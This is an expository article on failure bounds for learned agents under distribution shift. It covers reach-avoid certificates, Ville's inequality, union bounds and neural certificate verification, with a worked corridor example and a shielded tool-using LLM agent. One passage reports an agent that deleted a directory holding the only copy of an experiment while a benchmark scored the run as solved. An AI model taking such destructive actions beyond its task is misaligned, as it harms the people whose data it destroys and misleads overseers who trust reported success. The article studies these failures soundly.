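# Per-episode failure bounds for learned agents under distribution shift

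## What a failure bound for one episode says

Many robots and software agents choose each action using a policy, a rule learned from trial and error or from examples rather than written by an engineer. Today the policy is usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the agent from a starting state until it reaches its target, fails or runs out of time. A failure bound is a number b such that an episode fails with probability at most b.

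Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train many of these policies, normally maximises average reward, but a policy can earn an excellent average and still crash in one run out of fifty. Stochastic control, the mathematics of steering systems subject to random disturbances, deals directly with the probability of a crash. Researchers now apply its tools to neural-network policies, and either prove a bound from a model of the system or estimate one from recorded trials. In both cases the bound holds for the conditions that were modelled or recorded. Distribution shift is any difference between those conditions and the ones the policy meets in service, such as a wet floor or a software update.

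### Two agents and a corridor

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a driverless vehicle in a warehouse. The vehicle has to reach a loading dock without hitting workers, whose movements it cannot predict. Its state describes the situation at one moment, such as its position and speed and where the workers are. At each step the policy maps the state to an action, and the next state depends partly on chance: x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, ω_t), where x is the state, a the action and ω a random disturbance. The vehicle must satisfy a reach-avoid specification, which names a target set of states and an unsafe set. A run satisfies the specification if it enters the target set without first entering the unsafe set.

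Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat a software agent in the same way. The agent is a language model that makes tool calls, such as reading a file or changing a permission, and picks each call after seeing the result of the last. Its full state would be the whole transcript, so they reduce it to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory and whether it has write permission. In their test system, the agent must obtain confirmation and then change a production file. A read yields confirmation half the time and calls misfire with probability 0.12, so outcomes are random here too. The unsafe set contains the states that follow an irreversible harmful call. One action, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the episode safely. A filter called a shield sits between the model and the files and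 lets through only the calls permitted in the current state.

The arithmetic is easier with a much smaller agent, which moves among seven cells numbered 0 to 6 and starts at cell 2. Cell 0 is the target and cell 6 is unsafe. Each step moves the agent one cell, toward 6 with probability u = 0.2 and otherwise toward 0. The probability of reaching cell 6 before cell 0 from cell i is (r^i − 1)/(r^6 − 1), where r = (1 − u)/u = 4. From cell 2, this is 15/4095, or about 0.37%.

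### The parts of a claim

A failure risk of 1% can be checked only after someone defines failure and specifies the number of steps, the starting states, the environments and the policy. If the risk was calculated using data, it also needs a confidence level.

The probability of failure depends on which outcomes count as failure. After 10 steps, the corridor agent has hit the unsafe cell, cell 6, with probability 0.34%, and has reached neither that cell nor the target with probability 1.60%. The failure probability is therefore 0.34% if only hitting the unsafe cell counts, but 1.94%, nearly six times as much, if not reaching the target counts too. Both conventions are in use. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) requires the system to reach the target with probability at least p, so its b is 1 − p and a run that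 never arrives counts as a failure. Baheri and Wei bound only the probability of harm, so an agent that halts immediately never fails by their definition.

For software, a run can fail under either convention and pass under the other. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found the opposite case when they tested 19 models on chains of 20 linked web-service subtasks. After they excluded two suspect families of tasks, 77% of the failed runs had left the system in the correct final state and failed only on the answer they returned.

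Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses bounds on expected cost, which differ from bounds on the probability that an episode fails. Suppose one policy touches an obstacle for a single step in 10% of its episodes, and another scrapes along it for ten steps in 1% of them. Both average 0.1 steps of contact per episode, but the first fails in ten times as many episodes. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable limit on cumulative cost can imply a limit on the chance of any collision, but the two requirements are not equivalent.

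The horizon T is the largest number of steps in an episode. The corridor agent hits cell 6 with probability 0.16% within 4 steps, 0.34% within 10, and 0.37% with no limit. The probability levels off because the agent soon reaches its target. For a patrol robot that has no target and runs the same small risk at every step, the probability of failure keeps rising with T, and without a time limit the robot eventually fails. What counts as a step also matters. In Baheri and Wei's file system, an episode lasts at most 10 executed calls, and calls that the shield blocks do not count toward that limit.

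A failure bound also depends on the starting states and the environment. Žikelić and colleagues cover every state in a stated initial set. Pan and colleagues instead fix the required success probability and ask which starting states meet it. In the corridor, cells 1 and 2 meet a 99% requirement, but cell 3 does not, because its chance of failure is 1.5%. For the environment, Žikelić and colleagues assume that the function f and the distribution of the disturbances are known. Baheri and Wei assume that the file system responds to a given call in the same way whichever model issued it.

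The full claim for the software agent is roughly that, with 95% confidence over the draw of the logs, any controller behind this shield, starting from the stated state in this file system, causes irreversible harm within 10 executed calls with probability at most 5%. Dropping any of these clauses changes what the claim means.

### Every start, the average start, and confidence

Suppose the corridor agent starts at cell 2 in 90% of episodes and at cell 4 in the other 10%. It fails with probability 6.2% from cell 4, but its failure rate averaged over all episodes is 0.95%. The agent therefore satisfies a 1% bound on the average failure rate, but not a 1% bound on the failure probability from every starting state. A customer whose site always starts the agent at cell 4 should expect it to fail in 6.2% of episodes.

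Suppose nobody knows u, and an engineer runs 300 independent trials with starts drawn in those proportions and sees no failure. The engineer can then state with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is at most 1%, because a policy with a true rate of 1% completes 300 trials without a failure only about one time in twenty. The 95% confidence refers to the testing procedure, which yields a correct bound at least 95% of the time over many repetitions. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives bounds of this sort for robots under two assumptions. The simulator must reproduce the randomness of the real system exactly, and the rollouts, meaning the recorded trial episodes, must be independent draws from the same distribution.

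An average failure rate can also hide variation between sites. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid on which the agent has to survive five steps, each with slip probability p, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)^5. A slip probability of 0.2% at every site gives a failure rate of 1%. The average is also 1% if the agent always succeeds at 99 sites and always fails at the hundredth. The two cases are equivalent for someone who will run a single episode at a randomly drawn site. Someone who will run the agent at one site for a year would rather bound the share of sites where its success rate falls below a threshold, and Schnitzer and colleagues construct that kind of bound. The two kinds of bound also have different data requirements. Repeated runs at one site share its peculiarities, so a thousand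 rollouts there are not a thousand independent samples of the next episode at a new site.

No version of the claim establishes how a particular run will end. At a failure rate of 1%, the probability of at least one failure in the first ten episodes is about 10%, so a single failure there does not refute the claim. Three failures in ten would count against it, since the chance of that is roughly 1 in 9,000. A bound also describes the risk only as of the start of the episode. If the corridor agent starts in cell 2 and happens to reach cell 5, its risk from there on is 25%, but the 0.37% was still correct at the start.

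### From one step to a fleet

Risk can be stated per step, per episode or per fleet, and people often confuse the three. If each step independently carries a risk q, an episode of T steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^T. A risk of 0.001 per step therefore gives about a 39% chance of failure over 500 steps. The same formula applies across episodes: if each of 100 independent episodes has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

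Steps in a real episode are rarely independent. For example, a vehicle that is close to a wall now will be close to it a moment later. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (Patil and Tanaka, 2021) starts from the exact chance of surviving the episode, which is a product over steps. Each factor is the chance of surviving that step given that the robot has survived all the earlier ones. If the risk at each step is at most 0.001 whatever has happened before, every factor is at least 0.999, and 39% is a valid bound on the chance of failure without assuming independence.

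Often, though, 0.001 is only the overall chance of being in collision at a given step, not conditioned on earlier steps. The formula for independent steps can then overestimate or underestimate the episode's risk. The union bound is still safe to use. It limits the chance that at least one of several events occurs to at most the sum of their chances, which here is 500 × 0.001 = 50%. The episode is also at least as risky as its riskiest step, which gives a lower bound of 0.1%. Without more knowledge of how the steps depend on each other, the episode's risk may be anywhere between 0.1% and 50%.

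That is a wide gap, and in practice the union bound tends to be far above the true failure probability. Patil and Tanaka compared it with simulation on 100 robot paths, and it was off by 41 percentage points on average. Hunter's inequality, which subtracts the overlap between selected pairs of steps, was off by 9 and took about two seconds of computing per path. Motion planners still use the union bound because a sum is easy to divide among time steps. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) describes how they give each step a share of the episode's risk budget, and warns that the result can be severely conservative. A budget of 1% spread evenly over 500 steps leaves 0.002% for each.

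A risk per step also means little without the length of the step. Suppose an engineer checks the same path at ten times as many points, and the chance of being in collision at any one point stays at 0.001. The formula for independent steps then gives a 99% chance of collision, even though the path has not changed. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) makes the general point that, under independence, the computed risk of every path approaches 1 as the steps get shorter.

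Writers on language-model agents often estimate the chance of a flawless run by multiplying per-step success rates, which assumes that steps fail independently. At 99% reliability per step, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps, a figure that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers only as a baseline. The data consistently depart from it. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong, so errors cluster in some runs and leave others error-free. Wan and colleagues multiplied the success rates of single subtasks and predicted that 41.4% of their 20-subtask chains would pass, but 74.4% did. Some of that gap comes from the grading, since a chain need not pass every intermediate check that its subtasks would face alone, but the independence formula predicts these agents' success rates poorly either way.

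Fleets raise the same problem. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models. When a model attempted one task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Suppose 100 copies of one agent do similar jobs, each with a 1% chance of failure. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 63%. That figure is probably too high, and assuming independence probably understates how many copies will fail together. The expected number of failures is 1 whether or not they are independent, so an operator can plan with that. The union bound on the chance of any failure is 100%, which is uninformative. To keep that chance below 1% without assuming independence, each episode needs a bound of 0.01%.

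### What can move after deployment

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which of five mechanisms changed: how an episode starts, what the agent observes in a given state, which action the running policy produces, which state follows, and what reward results. In a reach-avoid claim, the target and unsafe sets replace the reward. The corridor example shows how each kind of change affects a bound of 0.37%.

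| What moves | Change in the corridor | New chance of failure | Part of the claim that breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The agent starts at cell 4 | 6.2% | Starting states covered |
| Dynamics and disturbances | A slippery floor raises u to 0.3 | 2.8% | Environments covered |
| Observations | A sensor fault turns the agent round on one step in ten, so u = 0.26 | 1.3% | Environments covered, sensors included |
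| Policy | A retrained agent has u = 0.25 | 1.1% | Policy covered |
| Meaning of harm | Cell 5 becomes unsafe too | 1.5% | Failure event |

Evidence that an agent is robust to one kind of shift does not show that it is robust to others. Wibowo and colleagues found no learning method that performed best under every shift, either in the benchmarks they reviewed or in their own experiments. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested a shift in observations or in the way the policy runs.

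A bound that holds for every starting state still holds when the mix of those states changes, but a bound on the average may not. If the corridor agent starts at cell 4 half the time instead of a tenth of the time, its failure rate rises from 0.95% to 3.3%, even though the corridor is the same. If the dynamics change, neither bound is guaranteed to hold. A confidence level doesn't protect against this, because 300 trials without failure on a dry floor are good evidence only about dry floors.

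Observation faults are easy to overlook because many proofs leave out the sensor. Žikelić and colleagues implicitly assume that the policy acts on the true state, so a smeared lens breaks their assumption. The faulty images may also look normal. Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a working camera. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera is mirrored. The initial image shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the difference can stay hidden until the agent moves.

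Wibowo and colleagues count changes to the policy from compression or new hardware as shifts, but not changes from further training. Further training matters just as much for a failure bound, because new behaviour produces new trajectories. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated on one policy's runs is not directly valid for the next policy and needs a correction for the distance between the two. Switching policies within an episode can cause a similar problem. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026), a backup policy took over from the main one on a simulated hopping robot whenever the estimated chance of success fell too low. The observed success rate was below the 99% target, and the suggested cause is that the main policy led the robot into states unlike those in the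 training set. Baheri and Wei avoid the problem by bounding the worst that any controller behind the shield could do, so an operator can replace the language model without computing a new bound.

They list the limits on that freedom: the environment, the interface, the permissions, the yes-or-no facts that make up the state, and the definition of harm must all stay the same. The definition of harm can change without any physical change. If a company declares one more directory off limits, for example, the old bound still holds for the old list of harms, but nobody has yet computed a bound for the new list.

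## How a reach-avoid certificate bounds the chance of failure

An engineer with an exact model of an agent and its surroundings can, in principle, calculate the chance of failure exactly. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode. Let F_k(x) be the probability that an agent in state x enters the unsafe set within its next k steps without reaching the target first. F_k is always 1 in the unsafe set and 0 in the target set. In every other state F_0 is 0, because the agent has no steps left in which to fail. An agent with k steps left moves to a random next state x′ and has k − 1 steps left there, so

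F_k(x) = E[F_{k−1}(x′)],

where E is the average over the random disturbance. In the corridor, this average is 0.2 times the previous figure for the next cell up plus 0.8 times the previous figure for the next cell down. Four rounds give the first four rows of this table, and the last row shows where the figures settle.

| Steps left | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
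| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 4% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 5.28% | 23.2% |
| No limit | 0.07% | 0.37% | 1.54% | 6.23% | 24.98% |

If running out of time also counts as failure, F_0 is 1 rather than 0 in cells 1 to 5, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

*Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) proves that a recursion of this kind gives the exact risk for systems that combine continuous quantities, such as a temperature, with discrete modes, such as which heater is on. The systems in that paper only need to stay inside a safe set and have no target to reach. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (Summers and Lygeros, 2010) applies dynamic programming, the general name for such backward calculations, to the reach-avoid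 problem.

An engineer can also use the recursion to find the safest policy, by picking the action with the lowest average risk in each state at each step. Abate and colleagues did this for a controller that had to keep two rooms between 17.5 and 22 °C for 600 minutes, in 10-minute steps. The controller could heat only one room at a time, and a command to switch heating worked as intended 80% of the time. They calculated the highest achievable chance of keeping both rooms in range for every pair of starting temperatures.

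The answer is a table with an entry for every state, which becomes impractically large when the state has many variables. With 100 grid values per temperature, two rooms need 10,000 entries for each heating mode, and six rooms need a trillion. A warehouse vehicle that tracks the position and velocity of five workers has 20 variables for the workers alone, which gives 10^40 grid points at the same resolution. Longer episodes also need a finer grid because, as Žikelić and colleagues point out, replacing a continuous state with a grid point introduces an error at every step.

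### An inequality in place of the recursion

A failure bound doesn't require the exact risk, only a function that never falls below it. Suppose W is a nonnegative function of the state that is at least 1 in the unsafe set and satisfies W(x) ≥ E[W(x′)] in every other state outside the target. Then W(x) is at least the true risk from x, over any number of steps. To see why, note that W is at least F_0 everywhere. If W is also at least F_{k−1} everywhere, then in an ordinary state

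W(x) ≥ E[W(x′)] ≥ E[F_{k−1}(x′)] = F_k(x),

so W is at least F_k too, and the argument repeats for every k. The engineer can now guess a formula for W and check an inequality about a single step, instead of filling in a table round by round.

Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007) developed this approach for continuous and hybrid systems in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. In their worst-case setting, a barrier certificate proves that no trajectory from the initial set ever enters the unsafe region. In the stochastic setting, it gives an upper bound on the probability that a trajectory enters that region. The engineer doesn't have to compute which states the system can reach in either setting, so the method can treat nonlinear dynamics directly.

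Some systems have no useful W of this kind. Suppose cell 0 of the corridor is a wall instead of a target, and an agent there moves to cell 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays. The agent eventually hits cell 6 with probability 1, so no bound below 100% can hold for an unlimited time.

A weaker condition still gives a bound for a fixed horizon. If W rises on average by at most c per step, so that E[W(x′)] ≤ W(x) + c, the same induction shows that the risk over T steps is at most W(x_0) + cT, where x_0 is the starting state. For the patrolling agent, W(x) = 3^(x−2)/81 satisfies this condition with c = 0.055 percentage points, because it falls on average in cells 1 to 5 and rises by that amount in cell 0. Starting from cell 2, the bound is 1.23% + 0.055% × T, which is 1.8% for 10 steps and 56% for 1,000. The true risk over 1,000 steps is about 11%. The bound reaches 100% after 1,800 steps,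 so it is useless for longer horizons.

The union bound is a special case. If the risk at each step is at most 0.001 whatever has happened before, an engineer can set W to 0 in every safe state and c to 0.001, which gives a failure bound of 0.001 × T. A W that distinguishes states near the unsafe set from states far away can give a tighter bound.

### The four conditions

An agent that never moves can have a perfect barrier certificate. To prove that the agent also arrives, Žikelić and colleagues introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. For a fixed policy and a failure bound b, it is a function V of the state with four properties:

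1. Nonnegativity: V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. Initial condition: V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
3. Safety condition: V(x) ≥ 1/b in every unsafe state.
4. Expected decrease: there is a fixed margin ε > 0 such that E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) − ε in every state outside the target where V(x) < 1/b.

If such a V exists, then from every starting state in the stated set, the agent has a probability of at least 1 − b of reaching the target without first entering the unsafe set. The bound has no time limit. Because the certificate uses 1/b, b must be greater than 0, so a certificate of this form can't prove that an agent with a nonempty unsafe set never fails.

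In the corridor, V(x) = 3^(x−2) meets all four conditions. It is positive everywhere, equals 1 in cell 2, and equals 3^4 = 81 in cell 6. One step up multiplies V by 3 and one step down divides it by 3, so the average next value is 0.2 × 3V + 0.8 × V/3 = 0.867V. V therefore decreases by 0.133V on average. This decrease is smallest in cell 1, where V is 1/3, so ε = 0.044. The certificate gives the bound b = 1/81, or 1.23%, while the true risk is 0.37%.

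| Cell | V | Average next V | Certified risk, V/81 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.41% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 1.54% |
| 4 | 9 | 7.8 | 11.1% | 6.23% |
| 5 | 27 | 23.4 | 33.3% | 24.98% |

Žikelić and colleagues' printed definition requires a decrease even where V equals 1/b. Their proof requires it only where V is below 1/b, and the difference matters here because V is exactly 1/b in cell 6.

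### Why the conditions imply the bound

The proof follows a stopped process X_t, a sequence that freezes at some random time, through an episode. X_t equals V(x_t) until the agent reaches the target or enters a state where V is at least 1/b. It then stays at 0 in the first case and at 1/b in the second. All unsafe states have V of at least 1/b, so if the agent enters the unsafe set before reaching the target, X_t ends at 1/b.

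X_t is a supermartingale: its average next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never above its present value. This holds after the freeze because X_t no longer changes. During the episode, X_{t+1} is never larger than V(x_{t+1}), because setting X to 0 at the target and 1/b in the high states can only lower it relative to V. The expected-decrease condition limits the average of V(x_{t+1}) to at most V(x_t) − ε, so X falls by at least ε on average at each step of a running episode.

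The episode therefore ends with probability 1. The margin ε is needed because Doob's convergence theorem, which states that every nonnegative supermartingale converges with probability 1, would still allow an agent to wait forever in a state with an intermediate V. X starts at V(x_0), loses at least ε on average per running step and cannot go below 0, so the average number of running steps is at most V(x_0)/ε. In the corridor this limit is 22.5 steps, while the true average is 3.3. (The printed proof omits the division by ε, which would give the corridor agent an average of at most one step, but the argument needs only a finite number.) X therefore ends at either 0 or 1/b with probability 1.

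The remaining task is to limit the chance that it ends at 1/b. Ville's inequality, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville, states that for a nonnegative supermartingale and any level λ > 0,

P(X_t ≥ λ at some time t) ≤ E[X_0]/λ.

A gambler who starts with $1, cannot borrow, and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a 1 in 81 chance of ever holding $81. If the chance were higher, the gambler could come out ahead on average by stopping at $81, which is impossible in such games.

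The proof stops X when it first reaches λ or at step n, whichever comes first. Stopping a supermartingale cannot raise its average, so the average of X at that time is at most E[X_0]. X is at least λ in runs that have reached λ and at least 0 in the others, so λ times the probability of reaching λ by step n is at most E[X_0]. This bound is the same for every n, so it also holds with no time limit.

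With λ = 1/b, the probability that X ever reaches 1/b is at most b, because the initial condition requires X_0 to be at most 1. In all other episodes X ends at 0, which means the agent has reached the target without entering the unsafe set.

Ville's inequality gives a bound of E[X_0]/λ that covers every step of the episode at once. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for only one step chosen in advance, so an engineer using it to cover 500 steps would have to add up 500 such bounds.

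### Avoidance, arrival and time limits

The guarantee of avoiding failure requires only that V is nonnegative, meets the initial and safety conditions, and does not rise on average, because the proof of Ville's inequality doesn't use the margin ε. To guarantee that the agent also reaches the target, ε must be positive. For example, a corridor agent that stands still in cell 2 keeps V at 1 forever, which satisfies the decrease condition with ε = 0. It never fails by hitting cell 6, but it never reaches cell 0 either. Žikelić and colleagues note that with ε = 0 and no target set, their conditions reduce to those of a stochastic barrier certificate. A patrol robot without a target cannot have both a positive ε and a risk below 100%, because a nonnegative quantity can't fall by a fixed amount on average forever.

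The theorem covers only eventual arrival, so an operator with a time limit of T steps has to add to the failure bound the chance that the episode is still running at T. The average duration gives a crude upper bound on that chance. If episodes last at most 22.5 steps on average, at most 22.5/T of them are still running after T steps, or 2.25% for T = 1,000.

The corridor certificate gives a much tighter bound because V shrinks by a constant factor. After T steps, the average of V over all episodes, counting V as 0 in those that have ended, is at most 0.867^T. V is at least 1/3 in every episode still running, so the share still running is at most 3 × 0.867^T. For T = 50 this is 0.23%. With a 50-step limit, the chance that the agent hits cell 6 or runs out of time is therefore at most 1.23% + 0.23%, or about 1.5%. For T = 10, the same formula gives a useless bound of 72% on the chance of a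 time-out, which is actually 1.6%.

### Why the corridor bound is three times too high

The bound of 1.23% is higher than the actual failure chance of 0.37% because of the choice of V. The average of V starts at 1. At the end of the episode, the runs that fail contribute 81 × 0.37% ≈ 0.30 to the average, and the runs that arrive in cell 0, where V is 1/9, contribute 1/9 × 99.63% ≈ 0.11. The other 0.59 is lost because V decreases on average during the episode. Ville's inequality allows for the whole 1 ending up in the unsafe cell, but only 0.30 of it does.

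A steeper function gives a tighter bound. With V(x) = 3.9^(x−2), the average next value is 0.985V and the bound falls to 0.43%, but the margin ε also shrinks, and the limit on the average duration rises from 22.5 steps to 262. With V(x) = 4^(x−2), the average next value is exactly V. The bound is then 1/256, or 0.39%, but ε is 0, so the certificate proves avoidance but not arrival. The remaining gap between the bound and the exact risk arises because V is still positive in the target cell. Subtracting that cell's value from V everywhere and rescaling gives the exact risk, (4^x − 1)/4095.

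For avoidance, Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) state the general result that whenever the chance of ever leaving a safe region is at most b, some function satisfies the barrier conditions and proves that bound. In one of their proofs, this function is the hitting probability itself, meaning the chance of ever entering the set to be avoided. So the method has no built-in loss of accuracy, but computing the hitting probability directly requires too much computation, which is why a certificate was needed.

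The true risk doesn't decrease on average, so it can't serve as a reach-avoid supermartingale. In the corridor, we can fix this by adding η times the expected number of steps left, where η is a small positive number. The sum then falls by η on average at every step and gives a bound of 0.37% plus 3.3η from cell 2. An engineer can therefore certify any bound above the true risk, but a tighter bound leaves a smaller margin. In larger systems nobody knows the true risk or the expected number of steps left, so how close the bound comes to the true risk depends on what function someone can find. Today, engineers usually train a neural network to be V.

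### Risk during an episode

A certificate also bounds the remaining risk from any state the agent reaches. If the episode is still running and the agent is in state x, the same proof applies with X starting at V(x) instead of at most 1, so the remaining risk is at most V(x) × b. At cell 4 this bound is 9/81, or 11.1%, while the true risk is 6.2%. The same V gives the certified risk for every cell in the table above.

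A supervisor could use V to stop the agent and call a human as soon as the certified remaining risk reaches 11.1%. V starts at 1 and has to reach 9 to trigger a stop, so by Ville's inequality the supervisor stops at most one episode in nine. The corridor agent actually reaches cell 4 in 5.9% of episodes.

By the same reasoning, the barrier bound holds for any distribution of starting states if the engineer averages the certificate over that distribution, as Abate and Ichtchenko state. For the earlier mix of 90% starts in cell 2 and 10% in cell 4, the bound is 0.9 × 1/81 + 0.1 × 9/81, or 2.2%, and the true failure rate is 0.95%.

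### What the proof takes as given

The calculation uses no trial data, so b carries no confidence level, but it is only as good as the model.

The average in the expected-decrease condition depends on the dynamics f and the distribution of the disturbance, so the engineer must know both. In the corridor, the factor of 0.867 comes from u = 0.2 and would change with u. The model must also include every state that the system can enter. If a gust can push a drone out of the region where V is defined, the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

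The current state must contain everything from the past that affects the next state. In Abate and colleagues' heating example, this means that random disturbances to the two rooms may be correlated with each other at one moment, but not from one moment to the next. A cold wind that lasts for an hour violates this assumption unless the state includes the wind.

The bound also holds only if the deployed policy is the one in the proof and acts on the true state. A sensor fault can change the average next value of V, and it makes the remaining-risk figure wrong because the supervisor reads V at the wrong cell.

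The certificate assumes that time advances in the modelled steps. A vehicle that is clear of a wall at two successive steps may have clipped its corner in between, and a certificate for the stepped model doesn't count that collision. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) shows that a stepped model can also get the dynamics wrong. Apart from noise, a system that decays continuously at a rate of one half keeps about 61% of its displacement after one unit of time, while a stepped model that removes half the displacement at each unit step keeps only 50%. The paper's certificate replaces the average change in V over a step with the average rate of change at each instant. If V is at most α at the start and at least β in the unsafe set, the chance of failure is at most α/β, the same ratio that gave 1/81 in the corridor.

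Finally, the decrease condition must hold in every state where the theorem requires it, including states that the agent almost never visits. The corridor has only five cells to check, but a vehicle with continuous position and speed has infinitely many states. Even if we test V at a million of them, the condition may fail at states between those we tested.

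## Finding and checking a certificate for a neural-network policy

A computer can find a certificate for a system with infinitely many states by alternating between guessing and checking. A learner program trains a neural network V on sample states until V roughly meets the four conditions. A verifier program then tries to prove that V meets them in every state. It returns any states where the proof fails, and the learner trains on those. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes this loop as an instance of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method from software engineering. Abate calls the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive, but notes that it works on many kinds of problem.

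### Training a candidate

Žikelić and colleagues start with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning, which earns a reward of 1 in the target set and −1 in the unsafe set. Their certificate is a network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Its last layer can output only positive numbers, so V is nonnegative by construction. The other three conditions become penalties, which measure how badly V violates them at sampled states:

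- In starting states, the penalty is max(V(x) − 1, 0).
- In unsafe states, it is max(1/b − V(x), 0).
- In other states outside the target, it is max(m − V(x) + τK, 0), where m is the average of V(x′) over a number of randomly drawn disturbances and τK is a safety margin that depends on the verifier's grid.

The learner adjusts the weights of V to reduce these penalties. It usually adjusts the policy too, because the policy's actions affect the next state x′. In one experiment, Žikelić and colleagues gave the policies only a fifth of the usual initial training and then ran the loop on three tasks. With the policies fixed, the loop found no certificates. When it could also change the policies, it proved success probabilities of 96.7% and 80.9% on two tasks but still failed on the third. The certificate therefore covers the adjusted policy, which may behave differently from the original.

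Even if all the penalties are zero, V may not be a certificate, because training covers only finitely many states and m is an estimate.

### Checking every state

The verifier divides the state space into small boxes, called cells, and checks a whole cell at a time. For the initial and safety conditions, it uses interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 0.1, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 must output a number between 0.9 and 1.2. The next layer receives that range, and the last layer gives a lower and an upper bound on V over the cell. These bounds are valid but can be loose, because the method ignores how quantities depend on each other. For x between 0 and 1, it bounds x − x between −1 and 1, even though x − x is always 0.

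The expected-decrease condition is harder to check, because V(x′) depends on the policy, the dynamics and the disturbance as well as on V. The verifier first bounds the average of V(x′) at the centre of the cell. It splits the range of disturbances into pieces, finds an upper bound on V(x′) for each piece, and averages these bounds, weighted by each piece's probability. Unlike the learner's estimate m, this bound involves no random sampling.

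To extend the result to the rest of the cell, the verifier uses Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. Suppose every state in the cell is within τ of the centre c, and write L_π, L_f and L_V for the constants of the policy, the dynamics and the certificate. Compared with the centre, another state in the cell leads to:

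1. an action that differs by at most L_π × τ, so that state and action together differ by at most (1 + L_π) × τ;
2. a next state that differs by at most L_f × (1 + L_π) × τ under the same disturbance;
3. a next value of V that differs by at most τK, where K = L_V × L_f × (1 + L_π).

The verifier therefore requires

E[V(c′)] < V_low − τK,

where c′ is the next state from the centre and V_low is the lower bound on V over the cell. If this holds, then every state x in the cell satisfies E[V(x′)] ≤ E[V(c′)] + τK < V_low ≤ V(x), so V falls on average everywhere in the cell. The number of cells is finite, so the smallest gap between the two sides of the requirement is a valid margin ε.

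If a cell fails, the verifier checks whether its centre violates the original condition or only this stricter version. If the centre violates the original condition, it is a counterexample that a finer grid can't remove, so the learner has to change V. If it violates only the stricter version, the verifier splits the cell and checks the smaller pieces. The method in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) chooses the size of the new pieces according to how badly the cell failed, and doesn't recheck cells that have already passed.

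### What a pass and a failure mean

If every cell passes, V meets the conditions in every state, and the theorem gives the failure bound. The bound holds regardless of how the learner found V or how badly training went.

A failed check is much less conclusive than a successful one. The cells may be too large, the Lipschitz constants may be too loose, V may be a poor candidate for a policy that a different V would certify, or the policy may be too dangerous. Even a genuine counterexample rules out only one V, so the algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown" rather than "unsafe" when it runs out of time. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a system that meets a reach-avoid requirement from a whole set of starting states must have a function that satisfies barrier-like conditions. A learner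 may still fail to find this function, and the paper leaves computation for larger nonlinear systems to future work.

### Why small failure bounds are expensive

V must be at most 1 in the starting states and at least 1/b in the unsafe set. It therefore has to rise by at least 99 between the two for a failure bound of b = 1%, and by at least 999,999 over the same distance for b = 10⁻⁶. A rise this steep requires a large Lipschitz constant L_V, which makes K large, so the cells must be tiny to keep τK below the amount by which V falls.

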